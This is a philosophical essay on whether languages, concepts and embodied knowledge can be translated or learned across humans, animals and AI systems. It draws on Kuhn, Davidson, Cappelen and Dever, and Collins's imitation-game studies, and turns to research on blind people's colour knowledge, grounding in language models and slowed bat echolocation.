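In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn argues that translating a language is different from learning it. Translation, in his strict sense, means following a manual that replaces each string of words with another and preserves truth. Kuhn agrees that, with enough effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another. But she may do so by becoming bilingual, and a bilingual person may be unable to write such a manual. On this view, Quine's linguist is learning a language rather than translating it. Kuhn adds that most of Quine's arguments could equally support the opposite conclusion, that there are often no exact translations.

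Some passages in Aristotle's physics look absurd until the reader learns that the word usually translated as "motion" covers every change with a starting point and an end point, such as an acorn growing into an oak. A footnote can explain a single word like that. Newton's mechanics is harder to translate because its central terms have to be understood together.

Kuhn describes how students learn Newtonian terms such as "force". They must already be able to talk about objects, places, times and accelerations, but after that definitions play almost no part. A teacher shows or describes examples of forces, such as a stretched spring or muscular effort, along with cases where no force acts. Children, like Aristotle's followers, tend to think that a thrown ball needs a force and a falling stone does not. In Newton's sense, both motions involve a force, and only motion in a straight line at constant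 speed does not. Kuhn still remembered the lecture in which a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass helped him give up the older intuition.

Students learn the word "mass" together with Newton's second law, *F = ma*. If a force of 10 newtons accelerates a body by 2 metres per second squared, its mass is 10 ÷ 2, or 5 kilograms. The law teaches students both what "mass" refers to and how bodies behave. A modern speaker also cannot simply add the older words to the newer ones, because a falling stone would then move both with and without a force. Kuhn therefore thinks that speakers must keep borrowed terms strictly separate from their own.

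People can compare two theories without translating one into the other. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* makes this point against Kuhn and Feyerabend, drawing on earlier philosophers who noted that terms with different meanings may still refer to the same things. For example, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian can disagree about the same falling stone.

Kuhn gives the best reason to think that people can understand knowledge they can't translate, but his examples all involve human learners who could watch the ice slide. Learning the words without the right body or skills is a separate problem. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that someone can be fluent in the language of a practice without being able to carry it out.

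### When a machine's category matches none of ours

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, ask what would happen if an artificial system's outputs had meanings we have no concept for. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. Investigators feed a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, court rulings, social media activity and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure.

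The factor may be a known disease or a new one that only needs a name. It may also be a cause that fits none of our categories, so investigators would not know what kind of thing to look for. In that case, they would still know that the system's output sorts things into those that have the factor and those that don't. The output works like a predicate, the part of a sentence that describes something. People might learn the category from examples or find a concept of their own that comes close.

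A second imaginary system makes maps and can improve its own methods. It stops using familiar geometry and mixes distances with times and political relations. Its symbols have meaning only in combination. Its maps may contain nothing that works like a name or a predicate, and people might eventually no longer recognise them as maps. Cappelen and Dever add that familiar words don't guarantee familiar content, since a system can print "Lucie is high risk" without meaning that she is.

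A follower of Quine or Davidson might insist that radical translation will always produce some result. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt this:

- The translator may recognise that the system is sorting things intelligently, yet find that no human category draws the same line.
- The method may never get started. Depending on the version, it requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, or with knowledge, or one who acts rationally. An AI system may have none of these.

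Davidson could accept the first reason, at least when most of the surrounding content is translatable, because he allows for isolated predicates that have no equivalent in our language. To the second, more fundamental reason, he would probably reply that a system without beliefs has no language, and so no alien concepts. The question is then whether something can have content without beliefs. Cappelen and Dever's description also fits an image classifier better than a system that pursues a goal through many steps. They qualify their point by noting that people build AI systems to serve human desires, which might give a translator a starting point.

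### Bridging

Cappelen and Dever call their first remedy bridging, which means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the foreign one without being identical to it. The simplest bridge is similarity. The German logician Gottlob Frege doubted that two speakers attach exactly the same sense to a name, but thought they could communicate if the senses were close enough. Another bridge is overlap, as when a description of a painting captures only part of what the painting shows.

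In the data-mining case, suppose 100 people have the foreign factor. Doctors find that 80 of them have heat stress, but so do 20 people without the factor. "Heat stress" is then a useful rough translation of the factor, but doctors who rely on it will miss 20 cases and treat 20 people for the wrong problem. They also won't know why the translation fails for those 40 people.

Sometimes a translator can find no similar or overlapping content and has to construct a mapping. "Ouch" expresses pain without describing anything, so a listener who used only descriptions could not translate it, but could treat it as if the speaker had said "I am in pain". The two differ in meaning, but the replacement preserves much of what the listener needs. Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication*", with an asterisk because it may not be communication in the strict sense.

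The mapping from "ouch" works because we know what expressions of pain do in human life. For a less familiar system, we would need to know what role its contents play, and our ideas about that role come from ourselves. Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to metasemantics, the study of what makes words mean what they do. They are open to answers that differ from those that apply to humans, but not to every answer. If someone claims that a pet rock's quartz crystals make it say that it is snowing, we need a reason to think that crystals could give anything a meaning.

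Their example of a better case is an economy-guiding AI whose outputs supposedly stand for probabilities over strategies in certain games. Interpreting the outputs this way is reasonable if it helps us assess what the system was built to do. They are fairly optimistic that we could understand even Wittgenstein's talking lion, because lions resemble us in many of the relevant ways.

If the role that content plays also differs too much, Cappelen and Dever would look for common ground one level up, in what makes that role the relevant one, and so on without limit. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund doubts that such an endless chain of explanations makes sense. He prefers a single general theory of meaning that covers human and machine language as special cases. This seems simpler, although nobody has the general theory yet.

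### Integration, and words we use without understanding

The other remedy is integration, in which we acquire the foreign content and use it ourselves. We could coin a word for the system's category, such as Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". We can do this in two ways, which give quite different results.

In the first, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce a word this way, but it adds little. We could also stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, but someone who knows no Greek would gain no more from the new word than from quoting the line. Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the word's meaning includes a reference to someone else's usage.

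In the second, which they call metasemantic deference, our reliance on the system determines what "gloobish" means but is not part of the meaning. If the system picks out property P, then "gloobish" just means P, and the foreign content has become part of our language. It is less clear that we can do this. Deferring to someone may require thinking that they know more about the subject, and an AI system might not know anything in the relevant sense. Deference that works between humans might also fail between humans and machines.

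Even if people could successfully defer to a machine about what a word refers to, they would not understand the concept. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell them apart. People are worse off than Putnam if nobody in their community can recognise what a word refers to. They could report that a patient is gloobish whenever the machine's light flashes, but they could not judge a new case with the machine switched off.

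### Could the structure of a language be alien?

Eklund thinks that Cappelen and Dever's data-mining example is not especially alien. He compares such categories with "grue", a predicate that the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Grue" is strange, and people might be unable to learn some predicates of this kind in practice, but it is still a predicate. Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure. Such a language might have nothing that works like a name or a predicate, or it might have no sentences that are true under some conditions and false under others.

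Unusual grammar isn't enough to make a concept impossible to translate. IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, in which Eklund introduces his ideas to a general audience, takes an example from the writer Jorge Luis Borges. In an imaginary language, the counterpart of "The moon rose above the river" comes out in English as "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned". The sentence relies mostly on verbs, which are familiar to us. Likewise, a language might contain the sentence "Socrates Plato", made up of two names. If its speakers have a convention that such a sentence means that Socrates is identical to Plato, then only the sentence's form is unusual.

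Davidson elsewhere held that we cannot explain how any sentence works without understanding predication, which is saying something about something. Eklund replies that Davidson seems to have been thinking only of familiar languages. Eklund's own reason for believing in alien languages is largely that he finds the arguments against them unconvincing. That is a good reason to leave the possibility open, but weak evidence that such languages exist.

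AI gives Eklund a somewhat better reason to take the possibility seriously. If humans learn language with the help of inborn structures that serve language alone, as the linguist Noam Chomsky holds, then a network with only general learning methods may process language differently. If it developed its own language, that language might have a different structure. Eklund calls this speculation and sees no reason why a network could not also learn English with its ordinary structure.

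In *How to Speak an Alien Language*, Richardson (2026) claims that human languages can represent anything that any language can. He starts with a trick that Eklund had considered and rejected. When an angel says "flurg", we introduce the word "F" and let it refer to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund objects that "F" may refer to the right thing but doesn't represent it as the angels do, because "F" doesn't display its structure.

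Richardson answers that we can copy the structure too, with what mathematicians call a homomorphism, a mapping *h* that preserves the way parts combine:

*h(a ∗ b) = h(a) ∘ h(b)*

Here ∗ combines parts in one system, and ∘ is its counterpart in the other. For example, multiplying 100 by 1,000 gives 100,000, and adding their logarithms, 2 and 3, gives 5, the logarithm of 100,000. Someone who could only add could keep track of multiplication this way. Richardson's own example is the letter A. If the crossbar stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise, the whole letter displays the structure of "Socrates is wise".

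This shows that human symbols can mirror very unfamiliar structures, but it doesn't provide a way to find the right mapping. A translator who did not know how the angels' symbols combine could not begin.

Richardson accepts that a language could be alien in another sense, which depends on the difference between direct and indirect understanding. A listener understands a sentence directly if hearing it makes them entertain its content. For example, when someone says that the soup is hot, we think of the soup as hot. A listener understands a sentence indirectly if they represent the fact that it means such and such. Richardson calls a language alien if understanding all of it directly would take mental resources that human languages don't require. People could then say true things in it and know facts about what its words mean without thinking the thoughts that its native speakers have.

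Someone who uses "gloobish" by deference is in roughly that position. It is worse than using a phrasebook, because a person who looks up "flurg" finds only "F", whereas a traveller who looks up a Finnish sentence finds an English one they understand.

### Does a language model have a world of its own?

In a 2024 article, the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argued that large language models have no access to the things that words refer to, but build an internal reality out of word vectors and the relations between them. She calls this reality "a world", as distinct from "the world". Her argument borrows Immanuel Kant's idea of synthesis, the activity of combining many representations into a unified whole.

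Shane Denson's *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* uses Davidson to challenge that distinction. Denson agrees with Fazi that a model's output is real language, but he argues that, if so, it is about, however imperfectly, the same objects and events that we talk about. One of his examples is the "hallucination", a plausible but false statement by a model. We can call such a statement an error only if we take it to be about a world that we share with the model.

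Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that the error exists only for us. The model continues a text with probable words, and by its own standard the output is fine as long as it coheres with the model's other representations. Humans and machines exchange text but not necessarily meanings. She prefers to speak of three worlds: the human one, the machine's, and one that the two might come to share. She also denies that this makes truth relative. She thinks Davidson misrepresented Kuhn, whose later work treated incommensurability as a local problem affecting groups of related terms. She also holds that people can compare two ways of representing things without a common standard.

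Fazi is right that successful conversation doesn't prove that a model represents things as we do. Her claim that the model's world is self-contained is harder to accept. The arrangement of the model's word vectors comes from texts by people who had often seen what they wrote about, so it partly reflects the shared world. Models that take in images have a further link to that world, and trainers can penalise a model for false answers, which gives it a standard other than coherence. Denson's position also has a gap, because two speakers can talk about the same world and still divide it up differently, as the Aristotelian and the Newtonian do.

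### What Davidson's argument leaves open

The only sign that Davidson's imaginary foreigners have a concept is speech that we can interpret, but with the data-mining system we can also check whether its predictions come true. If it correctly forecasts who will fall ill in towns it has never examined, and no human category does as well, then it has probably found a real distinction, even though nobody can translate it. Davidson could reply that detecting a pattern is not the same as having a concept, since a thermostat detects temperature without having a concept of it. That would limit what we should call a language, but a machine might still detect things that we do not.

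At most, then, Davidson shows that we could never recognise a language that was completely untranslatable. Nagel's comparison gives a reason not to conclude from this that no such language exists. Partial failures of translation certainly occur, since the history of physics contains examples, and Kuhn shows that people can sometimes overcome them by learning. Cappelen and Dever's machines remain thought experiments, but the data-mining case requires only a category that fits none of ours, and Davidson himself allows for such categories. The map-maker would be a harder test, but people could compare its maps with territory they already know, an advantage that Quine's linguist lacks.

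## Can language convey what a different body knows?

Kuhn's physics students could stretch a spring or watch ice slide across glass while learning the word "force". It is less clear how people could learn a word if their bodies couldn't do what its speakers do. The best-known statement of this problem is the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it. Readers usually connect the remark with his idea that words get their meaning from a "form of life", the activities and interests that a group of speakers shares, and lions share few of ours.

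The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued for decades that computers cannot be intelligent without bodies, thought a lion could not have our concept of a chair. Chairs suit creatures whose knees bend like ours and who write or listen to lectures, and lions fit neither description. Dreyfus likewise thought that people can understand any skilled practice only by mastering it. According to Collins, this led him to hold that no one could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

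Collins answered him in a 1996 book review, which *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) quotes at length. Collins agreed that a society of lions would have no word like our "chair", but he thought this was because most lions have lion-like bodies and interests, not because of any particular lion's body. If a lion cub could converse and grew up among people, it would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as we do, despite having a lion's legs. In his view, a language has a word like "chair" because people in its community sit, but a speaker can learn the word without being able to sit.

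Collins's evidence was Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could not do simple things with her hands, yet Sacks found her completely fluent. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat had already used her case against Dreyfus, to argue that a computer could also learn language without a human-like body. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but doubted that a computer could become a member of a society. Collins and Evans later conceded that Sacks's account is not a reliable source on this point, because he wrote it for a different purpose.

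### Fluency without practice

Collins calls what Madeleine had "interactional expertise", meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. He coined the term after years of fieldwork among the physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by violent cosmic events. By 2000 he was arguing with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, about whether experience with a 40-metre prototype justified building machines four kilometres long. Collins could follow and press the technical argument, but he did no physics himself.

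Collins claims that someone who has spent long enough among cyclists can understand cycling well enough to judge technical questions about it as soundly as a cyclist. He doesn't claim that talk can replace training, since nobody learns to ride a bicycle from conversation. In its strongest form, which Collins and Evans call a bold conjecture, the claim is that no test using language alone could ever distinguish a fully fluent outsider from a practitioner.

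One argument that language can convey practical understanding comes from how specialists work together. A large physics project employs many kinds of expert, each able to do only one or two of the jobs. They have to understand one another's work well enough to coordinate it, and they learn most of this by talking. Managers can also move between projects, as Gary Sanders did when he went from managing LIGO to a project to build a thirty-metre telescope. Collins adds that everyone's practical experience is unique, so if only practice brought understanding, nobody would understand anybody else.

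These arguments show that people must gain a good deal of understanding through talk, but not that the listener ends up understanding as much as the practitioner. A manager may need to know only enough to see when a schedule is unrealistic, which is less than the strong conjecture requires.

Like Kuhn, Collins distinguishes understanding a language from translating it. He argues that a language can give an outsider much more than a set of facts about a practice, because it has absorbed the experience of everyone who uses it. A learner, he says, picks up some of this experience from which words go together and what speakers leave unsaid. Most people understand what a germ is, for example, although they have never scrubbed their hands before surgery, because they grew up in a society where people take hygiene for granted and talk accordingly. Collins and Evans add that without regular contact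 with practitioners, a fluent outsider's way of talking would become distorted or fade.

Collins's research also shows where language can fall short. In the early 1970s he studied scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. Even with detailed published instructions, none of them succeeded without spending time with people who had already built one. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe one reason. The design included a capacitor about the size of a car battery, and anyone working from the circuit diagram would put it on the bench. The wire to the upper electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (a resistance to sudden changes in current), and the laser failed. Builders with a working laser had mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. Visitors who copied this arrangement got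 a short wire and a working laser without having to know anything about inductance, and scientists only later put into words why it worked.

### Which body does a speaker need?

In 2020 Collins revised his position, partly because he had considered whether a human could learn the language of the heptapods, the seven-limbed aliens in the film *Arrival*. The question led him to distinguish three senses of "body". The individual body is what one creature has and can do. The species body is the typical body of a species, which over many generations has shaped the brain its members inherit. The generalised body is a minimum set of senses that humans and other animals share, including a sense of up and down, front and back, movement and gravity.

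Collins still thinks the individual body hardly matters for learning a language, but he now thinks the species body matters a great deal. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, in company as good as any infant's, and never learn to converse. Chimpanzees raised by people and taught to sign have had only very limited success. Collins concludes that the talking lion cub was a fanciful example, because lions have not evolved a brain that could learn human language. Madeleine had such a brain because she was human. He admits he was too quick to accept Lenat's argument, since a computer does not start with that advantage.

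Some differences between humans and heptapods would be easy to overcome. If the aliens spoke at frequencies humans cannot hear, a device could convert the sound. But if human brains could not decode the aliens' signals at all, or form their concepts, no amount of immersion would help. Collins therefore thinks that people can in principle understand any human culture through its language, but that there are barriers between species.

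Collins adds that humans probably cannot comprehend a world in which smell plays as large a part as it does for a dog. This does not follow from dogs' failure to learn English, since dogs may fail because they lack the capacity for language, which humans have. He suspects that differences in brain structure would stop us anyway, but the pets he cites are evidence only about what animals can learn from humans. Comprehension also comes in degrees. People can understand that dogs smell in stereo, even if they cannot imagine the experience.

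Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger brought the generalised body into the debate by arguing that Madeleine was less of an exception than she seemed, since she still had a body with a front and a back. Collins points out that dogs and lions have one too, so lacking one cannot be the reason they don't talk. The idea could matter only for computers. Nobody in the debate had worked out how many senses a creature could lose before it no longer had a generalised body.

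When Collins wrote this, computers still struggled with sentences such as "the trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", which require the reader to work out what was too big. Language models now handle them easily, although they have no sense of gravity or movement. A speaker can therefore become fluent without a generalised body. This fits Collins's original idea quite well, because the models learned from the words of people who have bodies.

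Collins and Thorne leave open whether the models understand anything and focus on what the models have had no chance to learn. As an example, they describe a paper that Collins once sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists, in which a physics professor argued that the standard kind of detector could not work. One recipient called it professionally done, but they all decided to ignore it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the same few names recurred in the author list and the citations, and the paper resembled older attacks on relativity that physicists had stopped taking seriously.

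Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking within small groups of experts, where no language model is present. They accept that a model might reach similar judgements from written sources, and that one admitted to the conversations could learn some of what it has missed. It would still lack the long general training in physics that the experts had beforehand. They therefore think a model is held back mainly by its exclusion from these groups, and less by its lack of a body.

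### Testing fluency with the imitation game

To test these ideas, Collins's group at Cardiff University adapted a parlour game that the mathematician Alan Turing had used as a model for his test of machine intelligence. In the simplest version, described in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017), three players communicate in writing. The judge and one other player belong to the same group, and the third player pretends to. The judge makes up questions, usually six to eight, that should require experience of the group's way of life to answer, and then decides which player is pretending.

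Collins played the pretender himself after studying gravitational-wave physicists for more than 30 years. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), an expert in the field set seven questions, and nine gravitational-wave physicists compared Collins's answers with those of a real colleague. Seven of the nine could not tell who was the physicist, and the other two chose Collins. The result is impressive, but it is based on one man's answers to seven questions. Collins also reports that he once tried to learn the theory of amorphous semiconductors in the same way and failed.

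The Cardiff group also studied colour blindness. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers as saying that judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision. They attributed this to colour-blind people having heard others talk about colour all their lives. The theory predicts that people with normal colour vision should do badly at pretending to be colour-blind, because they seldom hear colour-blind people discuss their experience. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, report that judges could pick out players who had not had this kind of immersion in others' talk.

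The group has published clearer figures for blindness. It summarises the results of a game as a pass rate:

*pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses*

The pass rate is 100% when judges are right only half the time and 0% when they are always right. Blind people who pretended to be sighted had a pass rate of 86%, compared with 13% for sighted people who pretended to be blind. If no judge answered "don't know", the judges were right about 57% of the time when blind people were pretending and about 93% when sighted people were. The blind players had lost their sight early in life, so some may have had a little visual experience. The researchers therefore told the judges to ask about things a small child would not have come across. For example, a judge might ask how far over the line a tennis ball has to land for the umpire to be sure it is out.

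An American team later ran a different version, in which blind people pretending to be sighted did less well. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked eight blind people, seven of them blind from birth, and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a busy road and to say aloud what they were thinking. Each did this twice, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine.

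The participants' descriptions of crossing a road show what sighted people miss when they pretend to be blind. One blind participant listened for cars going straight ahead in the nearest lane, because these would act as a shield against cars turning left. The participant also used the straight part of the kerb to line up with the crossing, and waved a hand to warn drivers. A sighted pretender mentioned listening to the traffic and finding the button, but spoke mostly about the crossing signal's beeps. On average, blind people's descriptions were 338 words long and sighted pretenders' were 184.

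Arsal and colleagues scored the judges with a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for someone only guessing and rises as the person gets better at telling real from fake.

| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 0.68 | 0.40 |
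| 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Sighted judges scored 0.67 with the blind pretenders, clearly better than the chance result the researchers had expected. Only the blind judges' score of 0.24 was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Blind judges were best at spotting sighted pretenders, and ordinary sighted judges scored highest with blind ones.

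The American result is closer to Cardiff's than it looks. A judge with a d′ of 0.67 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 57% in Cardiff. The games also tested different things, since judges in Cardiff chose their own questions and compared two players directly, while the American judges saw one speech at a time and could not ask follow-up questions. Together, the results suggest that blind people can talk about sighted life very well, though probably not perfectly. Sighted people are much worse at talking about blind life because few of them have spent time listening to blind people.

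An imitation game tests understanding, because the judge may ask questions the pretender has never heard. But passing cannot show that the pretender knows what the experience is like. Collins himself doubts that a fully fluent outsider could imagine childbirth or torture the way someone who has been through it would. Similarly, Mary might pass as a colour perceiver while still in her black-and-white room.

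### What people born blind know about colour

The English philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but mistakenly think that "yellow" meant their texture. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny told the National Eye Institute (2021) that many people still share Locke's intuition. They accept that blind people can memorise the colours of things but expect them to lack any deeper understanding.

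*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars were. They also reasoned similarly about unfamiliar objects, and gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. A banana gets its colour from the kind of thing it is, and a stop sign gets its colour from its purpose, whereas a car can be almost any colour its maker likes.

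Language therefore seems better at conveying why things have colours than which colours they have. This is probably because people explain causes to one another but seldom mention what everyone present can see, such as the colour of a banana.

Many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. This knowledge of how colours relate to one another is structural in Lee's sense. Blind people also understand words for seeing. Blind adults distinguish "sparkle" from "flash" by how bright the light is and how it repeats. The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who began to understand "look" and "see" at about the same age as sighted children do.

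People also associate colours with emotions, and these associations seem to depend little on seeing the colours. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* found that colour-blind people linked colours with emotions in much the same way as everyone else, whether they saw a colour's name or a patch of it. Unlike people born blind, though, these participants could see some colours.

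Blind people's knowledge of how things look also has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they did not use colour when the researchers asked them to sort the same foods into groups.

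Mathematics offers a case where such differences matter much less. Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, recalls a theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that a sphere can be turned inside out without creasing, as long as its surface can pass through itself. No physical object can do this, and at first nobody could picture it. Several mathematicians, including Bernard Morin, who was blind, eventually found a way by working together. Wolfendale sees no good reason why humans, aliens and AI systems could not collaborate in the same way. In his view, many writers on embodiment mistake the bodily skills that help humans begin to think about something for limits on what any mind could think about. The example favours his argument because nobody can perceive the sphere's transformation in the physical world, so a blind mathematician starts at less of a disadvantage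 than he would with the colour of a marigold.

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

If blind and sighted people know many of the same things about colour, their brains might store this knowledge in the same way. The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi and her colleagues investigated this by comparing patterns of brain activity. Suppose a person thinks about a strawberry, a cherry and a banana. If a brain area's patterns for the strawberry and the cherry resemble each other more than either resembles the banana's, that area may contain information about colour. Researchers have to check that the area is not responding to some other similarity, such as size.

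*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that sighted people represent similarities between colours in the visual cortex, while people born blind represent them in parts of the temporal lobe involved in language. Bi's group found that one of these areas, the dorsal anterior temporal lobe, also contains colour knowledge in sighted people. Sighted people therefore appear to have two forms of colour knowledge, one from seeing and one from language, and people born blind have only the second.

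The same region appears to handle many other things that people cannot perceive. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* uses the fact that blind people can no more perceive a rainbow than they can perceive freedom, although only the rainbow is a thing. The study found that the outer upper part of the anterior temporal lobe supports knowledge that does not depend on any sense. A part nearer the middle of the brain responded more to concepts of things that people can perceive through any sense.

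Two further studies complicate the division. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, found that monkeys represent the typical colours of objects despite having no developed language, so seeing alone can evidently provide this knowledge. In humans, however, *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* found that colour knowledge in the visual cortex depends on a connection with the language system. Humans' visual knowledge of colour may therefore already include something from language, and a blind person's knowledge is not simply a sighted person's with the visual part removed.

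### What language models learn from words

A language model that has learned only from text is a more extreme test of what words can convey than a person born blind, who can still feel the shape of a banana, smell it and peel it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people on about 4,442 words, using two large collections of human ratings. One covers qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word's meaning is. The other covers how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and how much they use body parts such as the hand or mouth when dealing with it.

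The researchers also compared how the human and model ratings arrange the words. "Pasta" and "roses" may get similar ratings for smell, but when taste and appearance count as well, "pasta" ends up closer to "noodles". The Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where several of the researchers work, reports that the models' arrangements were most like the human ones for qualities that do not involve the senses or movement, less similar for the senses and least similar for movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, came closer to people than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which learned from text alone.

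Images could plausibly explain the improvement, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), warned that adding more sensory input might not bring steady improvement. It also suggested that partial access to the senses could be enough for a human-like range of concepts. Experience may not be the only remedy, since other researchers improved a model's estimates of the age at which people learn words by training it on 2,000 human ratings.

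The models that Xu and colleagues tested are now several generations old. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) suggests that a gap remains, although it looks at abstract words and asks a different question. It repeated two psychological experiments with 21 models. When people list what comes to mind for an abstract word, they often mention bodily sensations, emotions and social situations. The models' lists had a different balance, and their correlation with the human results was at most 0.37 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with a ceiling above 0.9 based on human answers. The models came closer to people when the researchers asked them directly for ratings.

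The study also broke down the internal vectors of Google's Gemma models into simpler features and found some related to the senses, internal states and social life. The models therefore seem to have some of the relevant information but use it less than people do when describing a word freely. The blind participants who could name the colours of fruit but did not sort by them showed a similar pattern. In both cases, a questionnaire that asks only for facts would overestimate how similar the two ways of thinking are.

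### Skills, and groups that do not talk

Know-how raises a further difficulty, because a learner with a different body may be unable to make the movements that a teacher describes or demonstrates. The computer scientists Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn call this the correspondence problem. An imitator has to find actions of its own that correspond to those of a model with a different body. In chess, for example, when a bishop moves two squares diagonally, a rook can reach the same square in two moves by a different route. When a rook moves one square forward, a bishop cannot copy it, because a bishop always stays on squares of one colour. An imitator may therefore have to choose whether to copy the result, the route or the individual movements. Several psychological theories hold that people solve the problem by working out what the other person is trying to achieve. Language can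 help by stating the goal. A person can tell a robot with a two-fingered gripper to put the pen in the cup, but a description of how human fingers hold the pen is of little use, so the robot has to find its own grip by calculation or practice.

Collins's route also requires a group that talks about what it does. He gives war as a possible exception among humans. Soldiers who have been at the front are often reluctant to describe it, and much of the public language of war is propaganda, so an outsider may have no good source to learn from. Blind people can learn about colour because millions of sighted people around them talk about it, but no community of bats discusses echoes in a language that a human could learn. People who talk about bats learned about them from recordings and experiments, so someone who became fluent in their language would understand bats as a researcher does.

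## How can one sense take in what another detects?

An instrument can turn a signal that human senses miss into one that they pick up. For example, people can use a microphone to detect bat calls without sharing a language with bats. Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, argues that instruments have widened our access to the world so much that empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from observation, should stop taking human abilities as its standard.

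In *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Humphreys distinguishes three ways instruments extend us. Extrapolation gives us more of a sense we already have, as a telescope does for sight. Conversion makes information from one sense available to another, as when a sonar operator watches underwater echoes on a screen. Augmentation gives us access to properties that no human sense detects, such as magnetism. In a review of the book, Thagard sums up the underlying idea as treating instruments as property detectors, which can give us good grounds for believing in properties nobody has observed directly.

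The right label depends on whose body one starts from. A device that makes ultrasound audible extends human hearing, so it is extrapolation, but it also converts sounds a bat can hear into sounds a human can hear. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* (Alvarado, 2023) raises the possibility, in a note, that if some machines count as knowers in their own right, they may have augmentations that humans cannot share.

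### Slowing down a bat

Bat researchers use detectors that record a call and replay it at a tenth of the speed. Suppose a bat's call sweeps from 80 down to 40 kilohertz in 5 milliseconds. Human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz, so we can't hear it. Replayed ten times slower, the call becomes a chirp that drops from 8 to 4 kilohertz over 50 milliseconds, which most people can hear easily.

The echo slows down too. If a moth is 1.7 metres away, the sound travels 3.4 metres there and back at about 340 metres per second:

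*t = 2d / c = 3.4 / 340 = 0.01 seconds*

The echo therefore reaches the bat 10 milliseconds after the call begins, but a person listening to the slowed recording hears it after 100 milliseconds. At the original speed, a human would probably have heard the call and its echo as one sound, even if the pitch had been low enough to hear.

Slowing the sound preserves much of its pattern. The call still drops by one octave from start to finish. The events keep their order, and the echo still arrives after a delay twice as long as the call. Some information about shape also remains. If two reflecting points left gaps every 10 kilohertz in the original echo, the slowed echo has gaps every 1 kilohertz, which can change the tone a listener hears. Anyone who knows how much the sound was slowed can calculate the original distances.

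A bat adjusts each call in response to the last echoes, but a person listening to the slowed version can't control the calls this way, because the playback takes ten seconds to cover one second of hunting. In the last stage of an attack, many bats call more than 150 times a second. By the time the listener hears an echo 100 milliseconds after a call, a bat calling at that rate could have made about 15 more calls.

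The listener also loses the fine timing between the ears. Most detectors have only one microphone, and adding a second at the spacing of human ears, about 20 centimetres, would not fix this. Sound from the side would reach the farther microphone roughly 0.6 milliseconds late, and slowing the recording tenfold would stretch that delay to 6 milliseconds, far longer than sound from any direction produces at human ears. Placing the microphones 2 centimetres apart, closer to the spacing of a bat's ears, would bring the slowed delay back to 0.6 milliseconds, but it would not reproduce the way a bat's ears and head filter the sound.

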